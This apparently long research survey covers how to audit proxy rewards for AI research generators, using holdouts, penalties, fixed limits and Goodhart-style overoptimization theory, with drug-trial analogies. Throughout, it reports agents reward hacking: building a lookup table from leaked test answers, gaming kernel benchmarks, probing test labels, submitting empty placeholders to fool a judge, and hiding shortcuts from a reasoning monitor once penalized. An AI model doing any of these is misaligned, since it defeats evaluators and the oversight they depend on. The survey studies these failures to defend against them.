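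Their result also puts an older one in perspective. In experiments from 2025, choosing the final program by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. No real system could choose this way, but the figure suggests how much a poor selection signal costs. It probably overstates the cost, because a program chosen for its test score also benefits from luck on the test. With AIRA2's protocol, the same kind of ideal choice was only about 4 percentile points better than the actual one. (Medal rates and percentiles are different scales, so the two gaps aren't directly comparable.)

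Hiding answers works only if the agents can't find them elsewhere. On another set of 20 research tasks, AIRA2 beat the best published result on 11. The researchers read the code for those 11 and found contamination or an unfair shortcut in five. In one case, an agent had downloaded a public copy of the test answers and built a lookup table, which gave it a perfect score.

### Search and selection in self-improving agents

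The same separation is harder to maintain when one search runs inside another. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², in which an outer agent rewrites the code of an inner research agent. The inner agent sees a public score for each program it writes. The outer loop grades the inner agent on private data and keeps a rewrite only if the grade goes up. In eight days it tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778.

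The private data are a real holdout only for the inner agent. The outer agent reads the earlier grades before it proposes the next rewrite, so the private data guide its search. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the result on four outside benchmarks that the search had not used. The final agent matched or beat one that human engineers had developed over two years. On two of the four benchmarks, however, the version from step 47 did better than the final version from step 85, despite its lower private grade.

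Noise is a particular danger here. If a worse agent gets a lucky grade, it becomes the starting point for every later rewrite.

### Fresh data and later outcomes

Most of these holdouts contain new data for the same task. They can show that a program has memorized its examples or benefited from a lucky split of the data, but not that success at the task leads to any further outcome. In the fluoride trial, a second bone scan would only have confirmed the gain in density, whereas counting fractures revealed the harm. Scoring a one-hour run on fresh test questions is like doing the second scan, and the company would still have to train a full-scale model to learn whether the gain holds at that scale.

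One check by Srikanth and colleagues comes closer to testing a later outcome. They had agents speed up GPU kernels, small programs that run calculations on a graphics processor. The agents saw only how fast each kernel ran by itself. The researchers then put the kernels into complete training programs and measured how much of the speedup remained. By this test, the original agent had gamed the isolated measurement in 55% of cases and the final agent in 32%.

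Anthropic's Automated Alignment Researcher faced progressively harder tests of transfer. It is a team of nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, and its task was to train a strong model using only the labels of a weaker one. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

score = (result − weak model's result) ÷ (result with correct labels − weak model's result).

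A score of 0 means no improvement over the weak model, and 1 means the method did as well as training on correct labels. Two researchers spent a week tuning existing methods for judging chat answers and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

Wen and colleagues then applied two of the agents' methods to other subjects. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where it still doubled the human baseline. The second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse. Finally, they used Anthropic's production training of Claude Sonnet 4 to test a method that had scored 0.78 on the chat task. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise.

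So the gains transferred to mathematics and partly to code, but not detectably to production. The production test was a single trial of one method, and Wen and colleagues suspect that they extracted the model's preferences too crudely. Still, a company that had seen only the 0.97 would have expected a much better result.

Using several search signals at once seems to help. In a follow-up test by Chen and colleagues, agents developed defenses against prompt injection, in which text that a model is processing contains hidden instructions. When a single benchmark guided the search, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score on that benchmark, but −11.9% and 2.0% of the gap on two benchmarks not used in the search. Methods generalized much better when the agents had to improve scores on three to five benchmarks together.

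### Following a random sample to full scale

For the company with the one-hour runs, a useful audit would test two samples of ideas at full scale, one drawn at random from everything the generator proposes and one drawn from the highest-scoring ideas. The random sample covers low-scoring ideas, which would otherwise never reach full scale. But if the company picks 49 of 1,000 ideas at random, only about five will be among the top 100, which training favors most, so it needs the second sample to learn about those.

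An experiment by Chen and colleagues shows what an audit of only the winner would miss. For two faults, they ranked the agents' methods by development score and ran the Petri audit on four methods from different parts of the ranking. Lower audit scores are safer:

| Method's place in the ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, for comparison | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
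| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all of the improvement in safety had come by the middle of the ranking. The winners were much safer than the untrained models, so testing only them would have suggested that the development score was a good guide all the way up. With four methods per fault, Chen and colleagues can't tell whether the benefit stops at the middle or continues too slowly to detect. The worst deception method made the model more deceptive, even though its development score was slightly positive.

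The number of ideas an audit needs depends on how large an error it has to detect. For each idea, let

*d* = full-scale gain − gain forecast from the one-hour run.

If the forecasts are right on average, the mean of *d* is zero. Suppose the company wants to notice a mean shift of 0.2 percentage points, and *d* has a standard deviation of 0.5. With a two-sided test at the usual 5% level and an 80% chance (or "power") of detecting the shift, the sample size is

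*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.5 ÷ 0.2)² = 7² = 49.

Smaller shifts take many more ideas to detect, such as 196 for a shift of 0.1. If the company halved the standard deviation, for example by averaging several one-hour runs and starting paired runs from the same point, it could detect the original shift with 13 ideas. With ten full-scale results and the original standard deviation, it could reliably detect only shifts of about 0.44 or more.

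However, an equal shift for every idea would cancel out in training, so the company should mainly check whether the forecasts are worse for the top-scoring ideas than for ideas in general. Detecting a difference of 0.2 between the two groups takes 98 ideas in each, or 196 full-scale results.

Few companies could pay for that, and developers who train their largest model only once can't do it at all. They could run most of the audit at medium scale and test a handful of ideas at larger scales. The audit would then show whether one-hour gains persist at medium scale, but it would reveal little about whether they persist beyond that.

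With almost no extra effort, the company can draw the random sample before anyone sees the scores and decide in advance what size of error will count as a failure. The engineers who do the full-scale runs shouldn't know the one-hour scores, or they may repair the ideas that did badly. Moskowitz recommends blinded holdouts for a similar reason, and wants separate parties to propose, evaluate and approve any change to the reward.

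The generator must also have no access to the audit results. During Askarbekuly and colleagues' second experiment, a Codex run used a shared version history to read a competing agent's unfinished program. Its instructions had not forbidden this. The researchers discarded the run and gave each later run a copy of the files with no shared history.

Nobody appears to have tried the full design on a research generator. AIRA2, AIDE² and the Automated Alignment Researcher all search with language models whose parameters stay fixed, so their holdouts test the results of a search, not a generator trained on the reward.

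### When to audit, and what to do after a failure

Moskowitz proposes two kinds of audit. A triggered audit follows a warning sign, such as forecasts that become less accurate, a score that stops improving or ideas that become too similar. A scheduled audit happens at set times, even when nothing seems wrong. Both use money and laboratory time that could have gone into the search.

In the CAST trial, the surrogate showed no sign of the harm, so warning signs alone would not have been enough. Confirmatory drug trials are an example of a scheduled check on final outcomes. Some warning signs also appear in healthy searches. When Chen and colleagues' agents worked on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into harmful answers, they soon settled on one family of methods, yet their scores kept rising. An audit triggered by falling variety would have interrupted them for no clear reason.

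After a failed audit, Moskowitz would choose between three responses. The last column applies them to the one-hour runs:

| Problem | Response | One-hour example |
|---|---|---|
| Too little search | Continue | The forecasts are accurate, but few ideas so far are any good. |
| The proxy or the framing of the problem is inadequate | Change it | Top-scoring ideas gain much less at full scale than the forecasts suggest. |
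| No known candidate has some necessary ability | Build a new test and search for one that does | Every idea becomes unstable late in training, so the company builds a short test of late stability. |

His example of a missing ability comes from PCR, a method for copying DNA. Each cycle of heating destroyed the enzyme that copied the DNA, until researchers found a heat-resistant version in a bacterium from Yellowstone's hot springs. A test of which enzymes survive repeated heating would have provided a target for a search.

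Before choosing a response, it helps to know whether the problem is bad ideas, bad scores, or both. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) distinguishes what a system proposes before it sees any score from how far its evaluator departs from true quality. The random sample gives the company evidence on both because it includes final outcomes for ideas that the score did not select.

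Moskowitz illustrates the process with a hypothetical search for a way to deliver genes to the heart. The system designs virus shells and rewards those that produce the most gene activity in animals. A scheduled audit then finds that the best shell provokes a strong immune response. The system revises how it scores candidates, rescores the earlier ones and continues from a different one. When repeat doses remain a problem for every virus shell, it starts testing other carriers, such as fat particles. Moskowitz presents this as a research agenda and has not built the system.

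The closest existing system he cites is SAGA, described in *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2025). Its outer loop examines the current candidates, proposes new objectives and writes code to score them, while its inner loop searches for candidates that score well. In a search for antibiotics, the inner loop alone pushed predicted activity so high that the molecules became poor drug candidates. The full system detected this and added objectives for metabolic stability and resemblance to known drugs.

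Laboratory tests gave it some support. The researchers made 28 molecules, and four strongly inhibited *E. coli* at a high dose when combined with a compound that weakens the bacterium's outer membrane. One of the four was also nearly harmless to human cells at its effective dose. SAGA also designed nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, to attach to a protein involved in cancer, and three of the 24 tested did. SAGA's combined score significantly separated these three from the rest (p = 0.03), but no individual measure did.

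Three successes are weak evidence that the revised score is better. More importantly, the laboratory results came at the end and did not guide the revisions. SAGA changed its objectives in response to computed properties and, in some modes, comments from scientists. Du and colleagues also tested the highest-ranked molecules rather than a random sample, so they couldn't learn whether the score had rejected better ones. Moskowitz notes that a system that can rewrite its own objectives may choose ones that are easier to satisfy. He would add independent evidence and regular audits, and let only an outside authority change the system's ultimate purpose.

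### The cost of a holdout and how it wears out

AIRA2 could give up a fifth of its data and still benefit overall because it had plenty. Full-scale results are much scarcer. If a company has 60 of them and withholds 49, it can audit the reward well, but the reward will be worse because only 11 results are left to fit it. The standard errors of the reward's slopes will be roughly √(60 ÷ 11) = 2.3 times as large as with all 60.

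The loss need not be permanent, because the company can add the results to its training data after an audit. It can then draw the next sample from the generator's newest ideas. It would need a new sample anyway, because the generator will have changed since the old one was drawn.

Consulting the same holdout repeatedly is more dangerous. Wen and colleagues let their agents submit predictions for scoring without limit, and admit that this turned the test set into a validation set. Some agents trained with many random seeds, kept the luckiest result and built on it. Others changed the prediction for one test example at a time and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. Limiting submissions stopped these tricks only when the limit was about ten submissions for hundreds of hours of work. At looser limits, the agents used their submissions more carefully.

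Chen and colleagues' agents never saw the test examples, but some still exploited noise in the scores. The researchers confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better score. An auditor can reveal less by returning a single pass or fail for the whole generator instead of a score for every idea.

Repeated audits can let a bad proxy through even when each one draws fresh ideas, because the company can keep trying proxies until one passes. An audit with 80% power has a 20% chance of passing a proxy with the error it was designed to detect. If the company replaces each failed proxy with another that is just as bad, the chance that at least one of five will pass is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. To keep that chance at 20% over five attempts, each audit would need about 96% power, which takes roughly 84 ideas instead of 49.

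## How can a reward account for effects outside the intended pathway?

Until full-scale results arrive, an audit can't show that a reward has gone wrong. But the company can measure some problems much earlier and include those measurements in the reward.

In the one-hour example, the intended pathway has three steps. The idea improves how the model learns, the better learning raises the one-hour score, and the same improvement carries over to the full-scale model. An idea can also have effects outside this pathway. It may take a shortcut that raises the score without improving learning, or it may improve learning but also have a harmful side effect that the score doesn't measure.

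| Off-pathway effect | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data leak | Shortcut | The change adds web pages that contain the test questions. |
| Scoring bug | Shortcut | The change makes the scoring code skip the hardest questions. |
| Persuasive wording | Shortcut | A written proposal impresses a model judge by claiming results that nobody has obtained. |
| Cost | Side effect | The change needs much more memory at full scale. |
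| Fragility | Side effect | The change works only at one exact setting of the optimizer. |
| Loss of variety | Side effect | The generator keeps proposing versions of one successful idea, a problem that the next section covers. |

Shortcuts and side effects distort a forecast in different ways. Suppose a change to the training data gains 4% in the one-hour run, and changes of its kind normally gain 0.8 times as much at full scale, so the company forecasts a 3.2% gain. If 3 of the 4 points came from leaked test questions, the real gain is only 0.8 × 1 = 0.8%. If all 4 points are genuine but the change also makes full-scale runs unstable, which lowers the result by 5 points on average, the net effect is 3.2 − 5 = −1.8%. That 5-point loss is the direct effect *c* in the earlier sum *ab* + *c*.

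### Heart risks and diabetes drugs

Drug trials usually record deaths and other harms alongside the surrogate. But a trial just large enough to show a change in blood sugar is often too small to reveal a rise in heart attacks. Regulators faced this problem with the diabetes drug rosiglitazone. In 2007, Nissen and Wolski pooled the available trials and found 43% more heart attacks among patients taking it, according to *New Antihyperglycemic Drugs and Heart Failure*.

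The next year, the FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) set out how makers of new diabetes drugs should rule out a serious risk to the heart. It was formally only a recommendation, as *Report from the 1st Cardiovascular Outcome Trial (CVOT) Summit* points out, but it led to many large trials. The FDA still accepted HbA1c as the main measure of whether a drug worked, but companies also had to count heart attacks, strokes and deaths from cardiovascular disease. An independent committee decided which events qualified.

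They then compared the rate of these events on the new drug with the rate in the control group. *Saxagliptin for the treatment of type 2 diabetes mellitus* describes the limits that the FDA applied to this risk ratio:

| Upper end of the 95% interval for the risk ratio | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 1.8 or more | The drug did not qualify for approval. |
| 1.3 to 1.8 | The FDA could approve the drug, but the company had to run a further safety trial. |
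| Below 1.3 | The company had ruled out an unacceptable increase in risk. |

Because the limits applied to the upper end of the interval, a drug could not pass just because its trials had found no harm. Suppose two groups of equal size each have 50 events. The estimated risk ratio is 1.0, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.68 to 1.48, so the FDA would still require another trial from the company.

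The stricter limit takes far more evidence. For a drug that has no effect on risk, a trial with two equal groups has an 80% chance of meeting a limit *L* if the number of events is

4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (ln *L*)².

That comes to 91 events for a limit of 1.8 and 456 for a limit of 1.3.

By 2017, more than 160,000 patients had enrolled in these trials. None found an increase in heart attacks and similar events caused by blocked blood vessels, according to RAPS's *FDA revamps safety testing for new type 2 diabetes*. Some found a decrease, and the FDA approved empagliflozin and liraglutide for reducing deaths from cardiovascular disease. Blood sugar readings could not have revealed that benefit. A research reward should likewise be able to add points for good side effects as well as subtract them for bad ones.

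*Current perspectives on cardiovascular outcome trials in diabetes* (Schnell, Rydén and colleagues, 2016) describes the trials as short studies in high-risk patients, designed to show that a drug was not unacceptably worse than its comparator. Such trials reveal less about harms that take many years to develop.

### Penalties and fixed limits

A designer can put measured side effects into a reward by subtracting a penalty for each one:

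reward = *p* − (λ<sub>1</sub>*s*<sub>1</sub> + λ<sub>2</sub>*s*<sub>2</sub> + …).

Here *p* is the proxy gain, each *s* is the size of a side effect, and each λ is a weight that converts the side effect into lost points of gain. The alternative, which resembles the FDA's rule, is to set a limit for each side effect, reject any idea that exceeds a limit, and reward the remaining ideas for their proxy gain alone.

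These methods can choose different ideas. Suppose, using invented figures, that the company repeats the one-hour run 20 times for each of three ideas and counts how many become unstable. Under one rule, it subtracts 0.1 points for each 1% of extra computing cost and 0.3 points for each unstable run. Under the other, it allows at most 10% extra cost and three unstable runs per idea.

| Idea | One-hour gain | Extra cost | Unstable runs | Penalized reward | Within the limits? |
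|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger learning steps | 5.0% | 0% | 6 | 3.2 | No |
| Extra layer in the model | 3.0% | 9% | 2 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Stricter data filter | 2.5% | 3% | 1 | 1.9 | Yes |

The penalized reward ranks the larger learning steps first, although they made 6 of 20 short runs unstable. That is a bad choice if a failed full-scale run would waste millions of dollars. Fixed limits rule out the larger steps and put the extra layer first, because side effects don't reduce the reward until they reach the limit. A generator trained with fixed limits alone would tend to propose ideas that fall just inside them. If the company applies the penalties only to ideas within the limits, it chooses the data filter, which is probably the most sensible of the three.

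Weights work well for side effects that have a price, such as computing time. A company with enough full-scale results can also estimate the weights by adding the side effects to the regression of final gains on proxy gains. Rare disasters seldom appear in a few dozen results, so a limit is safer for those.

Like the FDA, the company should apply its limits to the upper end of the plausible range. Even if none of 20 short runs is unstable, the true rate of instability could be as high as 14%. Ruling out a rate above 5% would take 59 stable runs in a row.

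An idea that breaks a limit should also receive a low score, so that training makes similar ideas less likely. If it were left out of the comparison, the way ideas are when the company knows nothing about their class, the generator would not learn from it.

There is little evidence on how weighted penalties or fixed limits work for research generators, and nobody appears to have compared the two. Goel and colleagues' one-point deduction for long plans is a simple example of a penalty.

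### Testing whether the supposed cause produced the gain

Penalties for side effects do little about shortcuts, because a shortcut inflates the proxy gain itself. To find shortcuts, the company has to check why the score went up.

One way is to remove the supposed cause and see whether the gain disappears. Suppose a generator proposes to show the model easy examples before hard ones, and the one-hour score rises by 3 points. The company can keep all the new code and repeat the run with the examples in random order. If the gain drops to zero, the ordering probably produced it. If 2.4 points remain, the ordering accounts for only 0.6, and something else in the code produced the rest.

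That something may be a leak or a useful change that the generator did not mention, so the company shouldn't reject the idea automatically. It should find the source of the 2.4 points before rewarding them, and may have to move the idea to a different hypothesis class.

Another way is to use a negative control, a test on which no real improvement is possible. The company could hide strings of random digits among its test questions. Unless those strings have leaked into the training data, no training method can make a model guess the next digit correctly more than 10% of the time on average. Out of 1,000 digits, a model that wasn't trained on the strings should get between about 81 and 119 right. A model that gets 300 right was almost certainly trained on them.

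A proposal that only renames variables in the code is a control for the scoring system. Its measured gains should average zero, and their spread shows how large a gain chance alone can produce.

Each control detects only certain shortcuts. Random digits would not expose a bug that skips hard questions, and none of these tests would reveal a side effect such as late instability.

When a model judges written proposals, the obvious negative control is a proposal that contains no idea. That control could have exposed one exploit that Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) describe in *Debate as Reward*.

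### Exploits in *Debate as Reward*

Salimi and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5, a language model with 14 billion parameters, to propose methods for answering research questions taken from accepted machine-learning papers. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged each idea using the question and the abstract of the original paper. The reward was 1 if the idea matched the paper's core method and 0 otherwise. Salimi and colleagues chose this test because language models are better at recognizing similarity than novelty.

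The generator soon earned rewards without good ideas. Some of its proposals were too long, some were vague, and others had a lot of specific but irrelevant detail. Eventually it stopped proposing anything and wrote placeholders such as "your answer here". The judge had the real abstract in its input, so it filled in the missing idea itself, found that this idea matched the abstract, and gave a reward of 1.

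The average reward stayed near zero for about six passes through the training data, then rose sharply and settled near 1 by the eleventh. Anyone watching only this curve would have thought training had succeeded. Salimi and colleagues found the exploit by reading samples that had earned a reward of 1, an easy check that any developer can copy.

They then tried more than 50 prompts and several designs for the judge, comparing them on 177 ideas from their training runs, including some of the exploits. Seven experts had labeled these ideas as matches or not. In the final design, two copies of the judge model, called analysts, break the idea and the abstract into their methodological parts and debate whether the two match. A third copy then decides. The analysts are also instructed not to invent an idea when the generator has supplied only a placeholder.

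| Judge | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, one decision | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Numerical similarity of the texts | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Checklist of required method elements | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Two analysts and a final decision | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.78 |

The final judge gave no false rewards (perfect precision), but it missed 70% of the good ideas (30% recall) and was slightly less accurate overall than the single judge. Salimi and colleagues accepted this because a false reward can push the generator toward an exploit, whereas a missed reward mostly wastes a good idea.

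The waste can be considerable, though. The generator wrote eight ideas per question. If one idea in ten were a true match, the final judge would reward only 3% of ideas. About 78% of the groups of eight would then have no reward, and the generator would learn nothing from them.

The perfect precision is also less certain than it looks. The figures imply that about 56 of the 177 ideas were true matches and that the final judge accepted about 17 of them. Seventeen correct rewards out of 17 are compatible with a false-reward rate as high as 16%. Salimi and colleagues also used the same 177 ideas to choose among their designs, so the 1.00 does not come from a separate audit.

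They did ask experts to rate ideas for 30 new questions from PhD candidates, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Average expert rating | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 2.83 | 3.43 |
| Effectiveness | 2.93 | 3.38 |
| Feasibility | 3.29 | 3.13 |

The higher ratings for novelty and effectiveness suggest that the generator did not learn only exploits. But the trained model wrote ten ideas per question and chose the one it considered most novel, which may explain part of the improvement.

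The drop in feasibility looks like a side effect, because the reward did not measure feasibility. Ratings from model judges also fell, even without the ten attempts. On questions from one conference, the average feasibility score fell from 4.02 to 3.82. When the judges compared ideas from different systems directly, the generator's feasibility score fell from 5.00 to 1.39 on a five-point scale.

### Harms that a penalty misses

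Salimi and colleagues could add a penalty for impractical ideas now that they know about the problem, but a penalty can't account for a harm that nobody has thought to measure.

The FDA's 2008 rule had this weakness. Its three core events were cardiovascular death, heart attack and stroke. They did not include heart failure, although Ciani and colleagues report that rosiglitazone had increased hospitalizations for it. Researchers paid more attention to heart failure only as the later trials progressed.

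In March 2020, the FDA replaced the rule with new draft guidance (FDA, 2020). According to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Panel Will Reckon With Need For Diabetes Drug CV Risk* (2018) and its related coverage, the draft puts more emphasis on how long patients take a drug and on a broad range of safety checks. The company could similarly run some ideas for longer and record many quantities that don't affect the reward, such as memory use and performance on unusual text. It might then notice harms it hadn't anticipated.

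Even a harm that the company does measure can escape a penalty, because the penalty can make the measurement less reliable. Google saw this in a small training run that was not part of any production model. A penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the reasoning that the model writes before its answer. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

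| During training | Change |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the written reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was taking far fewer shortcuts, when it was probably taking more. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

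A short formula shows how this can happen. If *h* is how often the harm occurs and *d* is the share of cases that the measurement detects, then

average penalty = λ × *h* × *d*.

Training can lower the penalty by reducing either *h* or *d*. Suppose shortcuts in Google's run became 26% more common and the penalty applied only to those the model mentioned. Then *h* rose from 1 to 1.26 while *d* fell from 0.888 to 0.636. The penalty, *h* × *d*, would have fallen by about 10%, from 0.89 to 0.80, even though the harm grew.

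In general, a penalty on a sign of harm rewards the generator for removing the sign, whether or not the harm goes away. Training will favor removing only the sign when that is easier than removing the harm.

One small run can't show how often this happens, and *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* reports that training made written reasoning less informative in some earlier studies but not in others. Avoiding direct penalties on the reasoning may not be enough to keep it informative. In simple experiments, lukemarks and colleagues penalized a model for mentioning a form of cheating in its final output, and the mentions disappeared from its reasoning too.

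Such accidents have also happened with larger models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to its training signal in about 8% of training episodes. This is a loss for oversight, because OpenAI researchers found in *CoT Monitoring* that another model could detect cheating very effectively by reading a model's reasoning.

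Better starting models will help somewhat. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But a research generator receives further training on its own reward and could learn new shortcuts during that training.

The company should therefore penalize measures that are hard to improve without reducing the harm. For example, it should take an idea's cost from the computing bill, not the generator's description. It should also keep at least one measure of each harm out of the reward. For instance, it could penalize instability at the usual optimizer settings and separately record instability at settings that never affect the score. If the penalized measure improves over several rounds while the other stays the same, the generator has probably learned to pass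 the test without making its ideas more stable.

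## How far can a proxy be optimized before it misleads?

Selecting too hard on a proxy score can leave a company with bad ideas even after it has fixed every leak and penalized every side effect it knows about. Every proxy has some error, and an idea with an extremely high score probably benefited from a large one. Extreme ideas may also lie outside the range where anyone has compared the proxy with the final outcome. For example, slightly larger learning steps may help both short and full-scale runs, while very large steps may help the short run but ruin the full-scale one.

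The company optimizes a proxy harder when it picks the best idea from a larger pool or trains the generator for longer. How far the proxy can be optimized before it misleads depends mostly on how large its rare errors are.

### Choosing the best of *n* ideas

Suppose the generator writes *n* ideas and the company picks the one with the highest proxy score *P*. Each idea also has a true value *T*, which nobody sees. Measure both in standard deviations from their averages, and assume that they are jointly normal with correlation ρ. Then

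*T* = ρ*P* + √(1 − ρ²) *U*,

where *U* is a standard normal variable independent of *P*. Choosing by *P* does nothing to *U*, which still averages zero for the winner. The expected true value of the winner is therefore

ρ × *m*(*n*),

where *m*(*n*) is the expected maximum of *n* standard normal draws. For ρ = 0.7 and *n* = 100, it is 0.7 × 2.51 = 1.76. The company expected 2.51 from the score and gets 1.76.

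With 10,000 ideas, the winner's score averages 3.85 and its true value averages 2.70. The gap between them is wider than with fewer ideas, but the true value is also higher. Under these assumptions, selecting from more ideas always raises the winner's average true value, although each tenfold increase adds less than the one before.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give an equivalent result in the proxy's own units. If the proxy is the true value plus independent normal noise, the real share of any lead over the average is

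variance of true value ÷ (variance of true value + variance of noise),

which equals ρ². At ρ = 0.7, about half of a lead is real. They point out that noise of this kind can never make the true value fall as the proxy rises. In their own experiments it did fall, so something else must have been going on.

### When rare errors are very large

Normally distributed errors almost never reach five standard deviations, but when errors are heavy-tailed, very large ones are rare yet common enough for a long search to find.

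Suppose a scoring bug gives one idea in 1,000 the maximum score, ten standard deviations above the average, regardless of the idea's quality. The bug lowers the correlation only from 0.70 to 0.67, so it would be hard to detect in a validation study. But whenever any of the *n* ideas triggers the bug, an affected idea wins, and its expected true value is zero. The winner's expected true value therefore becomes 0.999<sup>*n*</sup> × 0.7 × *m*(*n*).

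| Ideas | True value without the bug | Chance that the bug picks the winner | True value with the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.08 | 1% | 1.07 |
| 100 | 1.76 | 10% | 1.59 |
| 1,000 | 2.27 | 63% | 0.83 |
| 10,000 | 2.70 | Over 99.9% | 0.00 |

The best number of ideas here is between 100 and 200. Beyond that, the company is mostly paying to find the bug.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) worked out the general theory in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They model the measure as the true goal plus an independent error and study what happens among the top scorers as selection gets stricter.

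| True value | Error | Stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | True value keeps rising |
| Bounded | Exponential | True value rises, then levels off |
| Bounded | Power law | True value rises, then falls back towards the average of unselected ideas |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | The measure becomes an excellent guide |
| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail | Higher scores go with lower true value |

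The fall in the bounded case follows from a property of power laws, even though the error is unrelated to the idea's quality. If an error follows a power law with exponent β and is at least *x*, it exceeds *x* by *x* ÷ (β − 2) on average. If β is 3.5 and the passing score is 10, an idea worth 1 needs an error of at least 9 to pass, and ideas like it that pass score 16 on average. An idea worth 0 needs an error of at least 10, and those that pass average 16.7. Worse ideas need larger errors to pass, so those that do pass exceed the threshold by more on average.

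El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimate how addictive its content is. The designers' measure correlated at 0.8 with the true goal across 100,000 settings. The setting that ranked highest on the measure scored 986 on the true goal, while the best available setting scored 56,539.

As a rule of thumb, they suggest selecting no more strictly than the top √(1/ρ² − 1) of candidates. With a correlation of ρ = 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% would take a correlation of 0.99995. At ρ = 0.7 the formula gives 102%, which rules out any selection. That is far too cautious if errors are normally distributed, because the best of 100 ideas was worth 1.76 standard deviations. Even when both tails were power laws, harm in their own calculations began only at much stricter selection than the rule implies. I would treat the rule as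 a warning about thick tails, not as a number to build into a system.

The table's fourth row matters for research because a few ideas may be worth far more than all the rest. If so, and if the proxy's errors are less extreme than these differences in value, hard selection is the right policy. Ordinary validation data contain few extreme cases, so it is usually impossible to tell from them which row applies.

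### Overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall directly in 2022. Human judgments were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of answers, then optimized a language model against these smaller models and tracked the gold score.

They measured pressure by KL divergence, which compares the optimized model with the starting model. For each output of the optimized model, take the logarithm of how many times more likely that output has become, and average the results. With *d* as the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed

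best of *n*: *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β ln *d*),

where α reflects the early gains and β how quickly they erode. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α ÷ 2β and is back to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. More training data for the reward model gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports similar curves for methods that train no separate reward model.

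Newer work connects the safe amount of pressure to the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that if true values are normal with standard deviation σ, no method can gain more than

σ√(2 × min(*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*))).

*K* is the KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons the reward is based on, and *p* is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once *K* passes roughly ln(*pM*), the data can't support any more gain, and optimizing further risks making the answers worse.

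In their experiments, reward models were trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons (*M*) labeled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The peak gold score grew in line with √ln *M*, with an *R*² of 0.992 for the smallest reward model, though ln *M* fitted almost as well (0.990). Growth is slow under either fit, and going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies √ln *M* by only 1.4.

For best-of-*n* selection, *K* is about ln *n* − 1, so a company could let the number of candidates grow roughly in proportion to its comparisons within the same hypothesis class. The theory gives only this growth rate, so the company would need final outcomes to determine the right starting number for a particular proxy.

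### Training on execution results

These experiments concerned chat answers. Si and colleagues applied pressure to research ideas, using automated experiments as the reward. They had two settings:

| | Pre-training | Post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Train a 124-million-parameter language model from scratch | Improve a 1.5-billion-parameter model at mathematics |
| Reward | 1 ÷ prediction error after 25 minutes | Best accuracy on validation problems within a fixed time |
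| Starting recipe | 35.9 minutes to reach a target error | 48.0% accuracy |
| Best recipe from evolutionary search | 19.7 minutes | 69.4% |
| Best human recipe | 2.1 minutes | 68.8% |

Evolutionary search does not change the generator's parameters. In each of ten rounds, the model received earlier ideas and their results, then wrote variants of the successful ideas along with entirely new ones. The share of variants grew over time. In the pre-training setting, this clearly beat generating the same number of independent ideas and keeping the best. Claude-4.5-Opus kept improving through the search, while Claude-4.5-Sonnet and GPT-5 soon leveled off. The 69.4% probably includes some luck, since the same validation problems were used to guide the search and to score the winner.

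Reinforcement learning, by contrast, raised the average reward but did not improve the best idea in each round, in either the post-training or the pre-training setting. Si and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B on groups of 256 post-training ideas or 128 pre-training ideas. Average accuracy in the post-training setting rose from 25.3% to 34.3% over 40 rounds, and the average pre-training reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds.

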